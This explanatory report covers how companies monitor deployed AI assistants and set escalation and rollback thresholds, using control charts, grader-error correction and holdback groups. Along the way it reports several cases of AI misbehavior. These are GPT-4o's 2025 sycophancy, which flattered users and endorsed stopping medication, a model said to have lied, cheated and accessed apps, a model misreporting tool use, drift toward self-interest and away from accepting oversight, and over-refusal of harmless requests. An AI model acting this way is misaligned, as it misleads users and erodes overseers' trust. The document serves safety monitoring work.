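# Setting Defensible Escalation Thresholds for Behavioral Safety Metrics in Deployed AI Models

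## What is measured, and what escalation means

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce replies, which a company runs as a service for millions of people. After launch, the company keeps training new versions, editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and adding features such as memory. Any of these changes can alter how the assistant treats its users. No staff could read all the conversations, so companies rely on *behavioral safety metrics*, which are numbers they compute repeatedly from a deployed model's conversations to track behaviors that could harm users. A *grader*, which is a classifier or second language model, usually labels the conversations, for instance by deciding whether the assistant refused a request.

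Testing before release does not remove the need to measure behavior afterward. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update models without changing their names, and that routine retraining can change behavior in areas far from the task that prompted it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), a simulated user brought delusional and conspiratorial ideas to ChatGPT-5 through the same API twice, two months apart, and the model's behavior completely reversed between the two tests.

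When a metric changes, someone has to decide how to respond. *Escalation* means referring a finding to people with more authority or responding to it more strongly. An engineer may investigate, a manager may pause a rollout that has reached only some users, or the company may carry out a *rollback*, returning users to an earlier version of the model or its settings. Escalation can also stop a model before anyone outside the company has used it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI dropped a planned release because of the model's conduct in internal tests.

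An invented service with 10 million weekly users will serve as the example. Each day its grader labels 100,000 responses to harmless requests and marks 2,000 of them (2.0%) as refusals. Of the weekly users, 15,000 (0.15%) actually show signs of emotional reliance on the assistant. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025); the other details are invented. The staff of a real service would not know who these 15,000 are. They would see only the people whom the grader flagged.

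### Refusal, drift and dependency

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the assistant declines. It is easy to count but hard to interpret. When it rises, users lose help, as when someone asks about the safe dose of a parent's medicine and is turned away. When it falls, the model may be answering requests it should decline. A single rate over all traffic cannot distinguish these cases, so developers test harmless and harmful requests separately.

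Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows why both measures are necessary. Without a system prompt, the model refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the best result among the recent Claude models compared, but gave a harmless response to only 94.67% of harmful requests, the worst result among them. With the consumer app's system prompt, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful ones. A team watching only refusals of harmless requests would have recorded this change as a deterioration, although the model had become much safer and only slightly less helpful. Anthropic saw a similar trade-off between two versions of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet. On cybersecurity-related coding tests, the newer version refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused harmless ones more often. A model can improve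 on both measures, though. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model scored better than its predecessors on both safe handling of harmful requests and helpfulness on legitimate ones.

The hypothetical service's 2.0% covers only harmless requests, so a fall would seem like good news. But it would also be a reason to check the harmful requests, because whatever made the model less strict with harmless requests may also have made it less strict with harmful ones.

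A plain count of refusals also leaves out help that the assistant withholds without refusing. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which can be partial or high-level answers where full detail would be unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. In the rest, users got an answer, perhaps a worse one, without any increase in the refusal rate.

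Drift is the distance between a model's present behavior and that of an earlier version. One way to compute it comes from Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. Put the same question to the model many times, record the share of each answer, and compare the shares with those from a reference run:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the two runs. The result, called the total variation distance, is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the runs have no answer in common. It doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever, and at the lowest randomness setting it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs. When they added that the user disliked that album, its share fell to zero and the distance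 was 0.90, although the model had only adjusted to the user's stated taste. They compared two prompts, but the calculation is the same for two versions of a model, where a large distance can equally reflect a repaired fault or a new one.

A small drift score does not prove that a model is safe either. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, gradually increasing the share that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not move, although the models had shifted in self-interest and in their acceptance of human oversight. One of the models reasons before it answers, and its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as that share rose. Kaplan damaged these small models on purpose, so the effects may differ in size in commercial models. Results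 for commercial models probably also depend on settings, since Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much negative behavior in GPT-4o through the API as in the chat app. A drift score therefore applies only to the questions, settings and interface used to measure it, and it can miss changes that users encounter elsewhere.

Dependency is even harder to measure, because it develops slowly in a person and is not a property of any one answer. A grader that reads a single reply can judge whether it encourages attachment, but not whether the user has stopped calling friends. OpenAI's "Emotional Reliance" evaluation grades replies, testing whether the model produces content that the company's policies on unhealthy attachment disallow. On deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI reported that the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between the August and October 2025 versions of its default model. That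 is a large improvement in the replies, but it does not show how many dependent users recovered.

Evidence about users has to come from following them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a joint study by OpenAI and MIT that surveyed more than 4,000 users and tracked 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The finding does not establish the direction of cause, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Measurement is also awkward because frequent return visits may be a sign of dependency, yet product teams count them as success.

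### Alarm limits and action thresholds

A metric's *baseline* is its level and ordinary variation when nothing is known to be wrong. Its *alarm limit* is the value at which a statistical rule signals that the metric has probably changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the alarm time as the first time t when a detection statistic W_t exceeds a number b, which the analyst chooses to control false alarms. The *action threshold* is the evidence at which a stated response, such as a rollback, becomes due. Unlike b, which does not account for harm to users, this threshold depends on how many people a change affects, how badly it affects them, and how much the response itself would burden them.

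The easiest mistake in this work is to confuse how clearly a metric has changed with how much harm the change does. Suppose the invented service's refusal rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2% in a day. If chance in sampling were the only source of variation, the daily rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000), or about 0.044 percentage points. The rise is four and a half times that, so something has almost certainly changed. But the change amounts to 200 more refusals among 100,000 graded responses, which may justify an afternoon's investigation but hardly justifies taking a better model away from 10 million people. Now suppose that true emotional reliance in the service rises gradually from 0.15% to 0.18% of weekly users. That is a serious harm, affecting 3,000 more people, but the rise could be hidden entirely by the grader's errors and set off no alarm.

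An alarm does not necessarily mean that things have got worse. The monitoring method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match events, and its alarm can go off when the match improves. Someone then has to check the direction of the change. If the alarm triggered a rollback automatically, the company would sometimes reverse an improvement.

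An alarm also means little without the rule's *false-alarm rate* on the model in use, which is how often the rule fires when nothing has changed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to two other models. On Llama-3 70B, one rule fired in 11 of 18 dialogues that contained drift and 6 of 12 that contained none, so an alarm was almost no evidence of drift. The same rule did better on Gemma 3 12B, firing in 16 of 18 dialogues with drift, but it still fired in 3 of 12 without.

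### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a deployed assistant for its behavior was not triggered by an alarm limit. In spring 2025 GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already given it several updates to personality and helpfulness. The April update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they were sure that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the worst of it. On Monday, April 28, they started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. (Georgetown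 Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) dates the rollback to April 29, presumably from its completion.) In the meantime users had reported, among other things, that the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back daily.

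That result was accurate but nearly worthless as a check on flattery, because people like being flattered. Training had made the flattery worse by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company was therefore testing the model partly by the same user approval that had made it more sycophantic.

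Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk with the new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's tone had opened a discussion channel about it. In either case, the managers had favorable numbers and staff misgivings that had not been quantified, and they launched the model. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls this the biggest miss of the affair, and OpenAI concedes that it was the wrong call. But testers may well have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI gave no figure for that, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the warning deserved.

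The earlier and more basic failure was that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work had not reached the launch process. A threshold can't catch a behavior that nobody measures, so the update would have passed even the strictest limits on the metrics OpenAI had.

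The same gap also undermined OpenAI's fix, which was to restore a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. A rollback restores the earlier version's faults as well as its strengths, so developers need to measure the fallback version too.

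### What makes a threshold defensible

After the rollback, lawyers and technologists at Georgetown Law listed open questions about who had authorized the release, which safety metrics OpenAI used, how the update had scored on them, and what the performance threshold for deployment was. A threshold is defensible if the company can answer such questions from documents it wrote beforehand.

The timing matters because people who set a threshold after seeing the results tend to put it where it suits them. OpenAI's managers had to weigh testers' doubts against A/B results when the product was ready to launch, apparently without a rule for which should prevail. The company has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, which at least decides in advance which takes priority.

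A defensible threshold also needs a known false-alarm rate, as the Llama result shows, and a stated link to harm. "Three standard deviations above baseline" describes only how unusual a measurement is. The critic will want to know how people are harmed at that level, and why that harm is worse than what the response would do to them. Finally, the reasoning has to be open enough for an outsider to check it and disagree with a particular step.

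For the invented service, "roll back if refusals look bad" fails on all of these counts. "Pause the rollout if refusals of harmless requests exceed 2.5% on two consecutive days" is at least a candidate. A critic could test it on last year's data and count the false alarms. They could also ask why 500 extra refusals a day in the graded sample are tolerable and 501 are not. Any threshold is open to that objection, but if the reason for setting it near 500 is written down, the two sides can argue about that reason.

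Three older fields have worked on parts of this problem for decades. Statistical process control grew out of factory inspection in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories began charting measurements to separate ordinary variation from signs of a fault. Control charts, and methods derived from them, are the usual way to set alarm limits.

Drug safety monitoring starts with reports of suspected side effects that doctors and patients submit once a medicine is on sale. Analysts look for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the reports, usually without knowing how many people took the drug.

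Bedside monitors and prescribing software have long interrupted hospital staff with warnings. Clinicians who receive too many needless warnings learn to dismiss them all, including those that matter.

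## Define the metric and measure its error and normal variation

A factory inspector who charts the diameter of a part has a gauge that gives nearly the same reading for the same part every day. A team that charts refusals or emotional reliance has to develop its own way to measure them. It decides what counts as a case and what to divide the count by, then finds out how often the grader is wrong and how much the metric varies when nothing unusual has happened. Without those last two figures, the team can only guess where to set an alarm limit.

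### What to count, and out of what

The numerator is the number of cases, but what counts as a case is not always obvious. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that two testing firms treated Claude Fable 5's handovers to a weaker model differently. Artificial Analysis, which saw a handover on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, counted the weaker model's answers toward the score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A monitoring team would also benefit from keeping both figures, because the gap between them widens if a filter starts diverting more requests.

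The numerator of an emotional reliance metric can count either user behavior or model behavior. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used "emotional reliance" to mean replies in which the model encourages harmful dependency. They found 32.1 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which also rounds to 0.03%. The two 0.03% figures are not comparable because the first measures signs of users' attachment and the second measures the model's behavior.

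The denominator can be messages, conversations or users. OpenAI's two attachment figures, 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, differ by a factor of five. If both use the same definition, and the average user sends *m* messages a week, then each affected user sends an average of 0.0003*m* / 0.0015 = 0.2*m* messages a week that show attachment, or four if *m* is 20. The same calculation would mean little for OpenAI's parallel figures on suicide, because the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and thoughts of suicide.

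A rate per message suits questions about the model's behavior, although it gives heavy users more weight. A rate per user is closer to the number of people at risk, but it can fall while that number stays the same. If the invented service gains 2 million casual users, none of them reliant on it, the true rate of reliance drops from 0.15% to 0.125% of weekly users, but the same 15,000 people are still affected. Reports should therefore give the count as well as the rate. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users came to 1.2 million people.

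A metric describes only the traffic it is calculated from. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled ChatGPT messages, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates would not show a problem confined to business accounts. Test sets of difficult cases are even less representative of ordinary use. OpenAI builds them from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

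Sample size matters most for rare behaviors. Among 100,000 randomly chosen messages, a behavior with a rate of 0.03% turns up about 30 times, with a standard error of about 5.5 (√30). The true rate would have to rise by more than half to be three standard errors above its old level. To detect smaller increases, a team can grade more messages, or oversample suspicious ones and reweight the results to match the real mix of messages. Williams and colleagues propose the second method for very rare failures.

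The measured rate also depends on the time window. If the same 10 million people used the invented service every week, a weekly rate of 0.15% could mean a four-week rate anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were affected each week, to 0.6%, if different people were. Using whole weeks gives each weekday equal weight. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 for fourteen days, starting a week after its release. That schedule suits checking a forecast, but it would have been far too slow to catch the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw four days after the rollout started. A service needs a daily rate to detect sudden faults and a rate over a longer window to detect slow changes.

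Finally, an overall average can hide a severe change in a small group. If one language accounts for 5% of the invented service's requests and its refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Groups may also need different definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that year's August update, describes stricter rules on emotional reliance for users under 18 than for adults. The same reply can then be a violation for a minor but acceptable for an adult, so a pooled rate would depend partly on how many users are under 18.

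### Grader error when cases are rare

OpenAI warned in its October 2025 estimates that because these conversations are so uncommon, even small differences in measurement can significantly affect the figures. *Precision* (positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged cases that are real. *Recall* (sensitivity in medicine) is the share of real cases that the grader flags. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

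The calculation also requires the grader's *specificity*, the share of unaffected users it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the invented service's grader screens all 10 million weekly users with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity. It finds 12,000 of the 15,000 reliant users, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,985,000, or 9,985 people. The dashboard therefore shows 0.22% of users as reliant, and about 55% of those flags are correct. The table compares this starting point with two possible changes.

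| | Truly reliant | Correct flags | False flags | Share of users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15,000 | 12,000 | 9,985 | 0.22% | 55% |
| True reliance rises to 0.18% | 18,000 | 14,400 | 9,982 | 0.24% | 59% |
| Specificity slips to 99.8% | 15,000 | 12,000 | 19,970 | 0.32% | 38% |

If 3,000 more people are in trouble, the flagged share rises by 0.02 percentage points. A very small drop in the grader's specificity raises it by 0.10 points, even if no user has changed. A drop from 99.9% to about 99.88% would be enough to produce the same 0.02-point rise as the 3,000 additional people.

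Low recall, by contrast, can make the measured rate much lower than the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader used on AI agents that carry out customers' transactions, and puts its recall at about 0.2. In the paper's main example, the grader reported no defects. Because it misses so many, a reported rate near zero is almost no evidence that the true rate is low. The paper calculates that if such a grader reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, though it offers this range only as an order of magnitude.

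These error rates all assume a correct answer to compare the grader with, but experts do not always agree on one. Psychiatrists and psychologists who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI gave no agreement figure for whether a user is emotionally reliant, which may well be harder to judge from text. To confirm a specificity of 99.9%, reviewers would themselves have to mislabel far fewer than one unaffected person in a thousand. In practice, specificity is therefore measured against a written definition and a procedure for settling disputes, and changing either can move the metric just as changing the grader would.

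### Correcting the rate and catching grader changes

If a team knows its grader's error rates, it can work backward from the share of users flagged to the share truly affected. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The flagged share *p* combines the correct flags and the false ones:

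p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For the invented service, this is (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.15%, as it should be.

A real team has to estimate *r* and *s* from human-labeled conversations, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for that rate and a way to divide the labeling effort to narrow the interval. In the invented service, most of that effort should go to unaffected users. With labels on 200 reliant users, uncertainty in recall would contribute a standard error of only 0.005 points to the corrected rate. With labels on 10,000 unaffected users, the team would expect 10 false flags, give or take about 3, and that uncertainty alone would produce a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.23% around the estimate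 of 0.15%. Narrowing the interval enough to detect a 0.03-point rise would require labels on more than 150,000 users.

A team watching for change can tolerate some uncertainty about the level, provided the grader's error rates stay constant. The errors then affect both weeks equally, and the difference in flagged shares divided by (*r* + *s* − 1) gives the true change. If specificity falls to 99.8% while the team still uses 99.9% in the formula, the corrected rate rises from 0.15% to 0.27%. The uncorrected rate rises by a smaller proportion, so the correction makes the false signal worse.

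Changing the assistant can make the correction inaccurate even when the grader stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when one set of human labels is used to correct a grader's scores for two different models. The correction divides by *r* + *s* − 1, a measure of the grader's quality, so any error in the estimates grows as this number approaches zero. On biology questions, one grader's quality was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Using a single calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. A new version of an assistant may write in a different style, so a team that compares it with the old version should label a sample from each. The team should also check specificity separately, because a grader with 90% recall and 90% specificity scores 0.80,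 the same as the invented grader, but would flag a tenth of all users.

To catch changes in the grader, a team can set aside a fixed collection of human-labeled conversations and have the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Because the conversations and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this reasoning to tell a changed judge from a changed product. The collection needs many harmless conversations so that small drops in specificity are visible. Among 10,000 of them, a drop from 99.9% to 99.8% means about 20 false flags instead of 10, and reviewers can read the new ones to see what the grader has started to misjudge. The team also needs to label some recent conversations, because the grader may remain accurate on last year's but do badly on new slang or a new model's style.

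When the team replaces the grader, it should run both graders on the same conversations for a while, or rescore old data with the new one. OpenAI rescores earlier models in its system cards, and cautions that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because graders, policies and datasets have changed.

### How much the number moves by itself

Once the grader is steady, the remaining task is to measure how much the metric varies on ordinary days. The 0.044-point standard deviation for the invented service's refusal rate assumed that responses were independent and that each had the same 2.0% chance of refusal. Real traffic violates both assumptions, which causes *overdispersion*, meaning more variation than random sampling alone would produce.

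Suppose the service's underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. Combined with the sampling error, the total standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.044²), or 0.109 points. A team that ignores the daily variation and sets limits at three times the sampling error will investigate whenever the measured rate leaves the range 2.0% ± 0.13 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, that will happen on about 22% of days with nothing wrong, or about 80 days a year instead of the one the team expected.

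Grading more responses makes this worse. With a million a day, the sampling error shrinks to 0.014 points and the limits narrow to ±0.04 points, but the real variation doesn't change, so the rule fires on about two days in three. Limits at three times the *total* standard deviation would run from about 1.67% to 2.33%. The one-day rise from 2.0% to 2.2% looked almost certain to be a real change when sampling was the only source of variation considered, but it is 1.8 total standard deviations from the average, and the rate strays that far about one day in 15.

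Part of the extra variation comes from people who use the assistant repeatedly. Someone who writes crime fiction may get several refusals in an evening, which are not independent events. If the 100,000 responses come from 20,000 people with five each, and responses to the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 and the sampling error rises from 0.044 to 0.052 points. When the pattern is less regular, a team can estimate the error by drawing whole users at random, with replacement, and recomputing the rate thousands of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled 82 scientific papers this way 10,000 times, keeping each paper's comparisons together.

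The weekly cycle in how people use the service accounts for more of the variation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slide decks to emotional support and medical questions. Suppose the invented service refuses 2.9% of harmless personal requests and 1.4% of other harmless requests. With Anthropic's proportions, its overall rate would be about 1.9% on weekdays and 2.1% at weekends, even if the model did not change. This cycle alone would give the daily rate a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points, nearly all of the assumed 0.10.

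A team can remove this weekly cycle by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, or by weighting the refusal rates for personal and other requests by fixed shares. With shares of 40% personal and 60% other, the adjusted rate is 2.0% every day. Single events are harder to adjust for. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply.

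Slower shifts in who uses the product can look like drift in the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of this to school holidays and to new, more casual users. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of ChatGPT messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Fixed weights also correct for these shifts, but only across the attributes that the team records.

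A drift score needs a baseline as much as a refusal rate does, because it is almost never zero, even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives each of two answers to a question half the time, and a team asks it that question 50 times on Monday and 50 times on Tuesday. The total variation distance between the two days' answers will average about 0.08. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend measuring this uncertainty by resampling the recorded answers. They also point out that someone has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same, a choice that affects the score.

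### Past data or a holdback group

A historical baseline compares the metric with its own past values. It takes little effort, covers all users, and may be the only comparison available for a sudden change in a version already in use. But when versions change often, each one has little history. The data that Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.1 ran from November 12 to December 9, 2025, and their data for GPT-5.2 began two days later. Four weeks include only four weekends and perhaps one holiday, which provides little data for estimating ordinary variation.

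Historical data also mix the effects of a new version with those of everything else that happened at the time. Williams and colleagues tracked their misbehavior rates weekly and found that, for the typical behavior, the rate varied more while a single version was in use than it changed from one version to the next. The change of version mattered more only among the largest movements. Edits to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation, but a team looking at a before-and-after chart would have the same trouble separating the effect of the new version from other causes.

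To deal with this, the company can keep a randomly chosen *holdback group* of users on the old version and compare it with users on the new version over the same days. Weekends, tax deadlines and news events affect both groups, so most of their influence cancels out. If the invented service graded 50,000 responses from each group every day, the difference in refusal rates would have a sampling error of 0.089 points for one day and 0.033 points for a week, before allowing for repeated use by the same people. If the grader becomes stricter overnight, that effect also cancels out, provided that the grader scores both groups and errs equally on both. Fiedler's results suggest that it may not err equally when the two versions write differently.

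A holdback group has to be large to detect a change in a rare condition. Suppose the new version caused the rise in emotional reliance from 0.15% to 0.18%. With 1% of users held back (100,000 people), the grader would flag about 220 of them in a week, compared with 244 per 100,000 among everyone else, a gap of only 1.6 standard errors. With 10% held back, the gap would be nearly five standard errors, but a million people would have to go without whatever the new version does better, possibly for months, because dependency takes time to develop. A holdback group also cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, such as the sycophancy already present in the March version of GPT-4o.

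OpenAI relied on a live comparison for its August 2026 update. In offline tests with simulated users, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm complied with policy, significantly fewer than the 96.7% for the model it was replacing. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The strength of the online evidence depends on the size of the experiment, which OpenAI did not give. Williams and colleagues found about 4 to 6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in earlier GPT-5 models. At that rate, an experiment with 100,000 graded replies would be unlikely to reveal even a 50% increase.

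### Forecasting a new version's rates

Both kinds of baseline describe versions that people are already using. Before a release, a company also wants to know what rates to expect from the new version, so that it can decide whether to launch and can recognize unexpected rates afterward. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation for forecasting these rates. Researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grader with fixed instructions labels it. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations, and the researchers compare the share of bad replies with the forecast.

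For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 undesirable behaviors, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and a revised set on April 20, after improving the simulation. The revised forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team had looked at the real rates, but they came too late to inform the launch. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either of two simpler methods: carrying over the previous version's rates, and extrapolating from tests on difficult prompts.

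Across several GPT-5 releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were around 10 times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. For replies that encourage emotional reliance, the researchers forecast a slight fall from the previous version's rate of 12.6 per 100,000 to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1.

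Even the revised forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before launch which behaviors will change that much. The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimated that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they believe was the main cause, so accuracy may have improved. OpenAI later used the method for GPT-6 Astra, running more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

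OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. A single simulated reply also cannot show slow changes in a user.

These errors limit how tight a pre-release threshold can be. For the invented service, an error of 1.5 times in either direction around a forecast of 2.0% refusals gives a range of 1.3% to 3.0%, so it would be unclear whether the new version would stay below a limit of 2.5%. Forecasts might do better for refusals of harmless requests, which were not among the 20 behaviors and are much more common than any of them. For emotional reliance, a company might reasonably refuse to launch a model forecast to double the old rate, which for GPT-5.4 would have meant a limit of 25.2 per 100,000. The forecast of 10.6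 would have passed, but the real rate of 32.1 would have exceeded the limit. A limit that stopped the release would have had to be below 10.6, and since the old version's rate was 12.6, it would also have blocked a model that had not changed.

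## Set alarm limits with control charts and sequential tests

A team that knows how much a metric varies on ordinary days can work out how large a change should prompt an investigation. The usual method is statistical process control, which rests on Shewhart's distinction between two sources of variation. *Common causes*, such as the changing mix of requests an assistant receives, are part of the process itself. *Special causes*, such as a faulty edit to the system prompt, disrupt it.

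*Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from an online statistics textbook, illustrates the difference between routine variation and variation with a specific cause. Its example is Patrick Nolan, an eleven-year-old who recorded when his school bus arrived for about five weeks. Traffic and boarding at earlier stops moved the time by a few minutes from day to day. On two mornings the bus came later than the chart's upper limit, and Patrick's notes explained both: a broken door opener and a new driver. It makes sense to ask what went wrong on those two mornings, but not on the others, when nothing did. A driver who changed the route after every slightly late arrival would have made the times more erratic. Similarly, a team that edited the system prompt whenever refusals were a little above average would make its refusal rate more erratic.

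### From a clean baseline to live monitoring

Control charting has two phases. In Phase I, the team plots past data, calculates provisional limits and investigates every point outside them. If the team finds a cause it can prevent in future, it removes the point and recalculates the limits. The textbook recommends at least 25 groups of measurements. It also advises keeping a list of causes and their remedies, so that whoever receives a later alarm knows what to check first. In Phase II, the team fixes the limits and plots new data as they arrive.

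Statisticians disagree about what to do with an unexplained point outside the limits. In the textbook's main example, on the electrical resistance of coils, the next step is to drop such a point and collect more data. Maghsoodloo, in lecture notes from Auburn University, treats it as a false alarm and keeps it. For an assistant, keeping it is usually safer. A team that deletes every unexplained bad day will set its limits too narrow, so the next ordinary bad day will set off an alarm.

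Many charts estimate the standard deviation from the moving range, the absolute difference between one day and the next, by dividing its average by 1.128. A lasting jump during the baseline period affects only one of these differences, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. But the estimate is too low when neighboring days tend to have similar values. If each day's refusal rate had a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, the estimate would be 29% too low, and limits set at three times the estimate would cause about 12 false alarms a year instead of one.

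*A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification* (Pestana and Brilhante, 2026) describes a potato chip factory where standard control charts failed. Sensors read the frying oil's temperature every 15 seconds, and successive readings had a correlation of 0.63. Even after averaging the readings in groups of eight, the charts signaled trouble on a day when production ran without a halt. Following them would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's own rules did. Pestana and Brilhante blame messy data, but correlation within each group probably contributed too, since averages of correlated readings vary more than the chart's formula assumes.

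A short baseline creates a further error. With 28 days of data, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 14%, so a team could easily estimate 0.095 points for the invented service's refusal rate when the true value is 0.11. False alarms would then come every 104 days on average, rather than every 370. One remedy is to widen the limits. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives an example with a baseline of 100 observations. To be 90% confident that false alarms are as rare as intended, a team must raise the multiplier of the standard deviation from 2.94 to 3.38.

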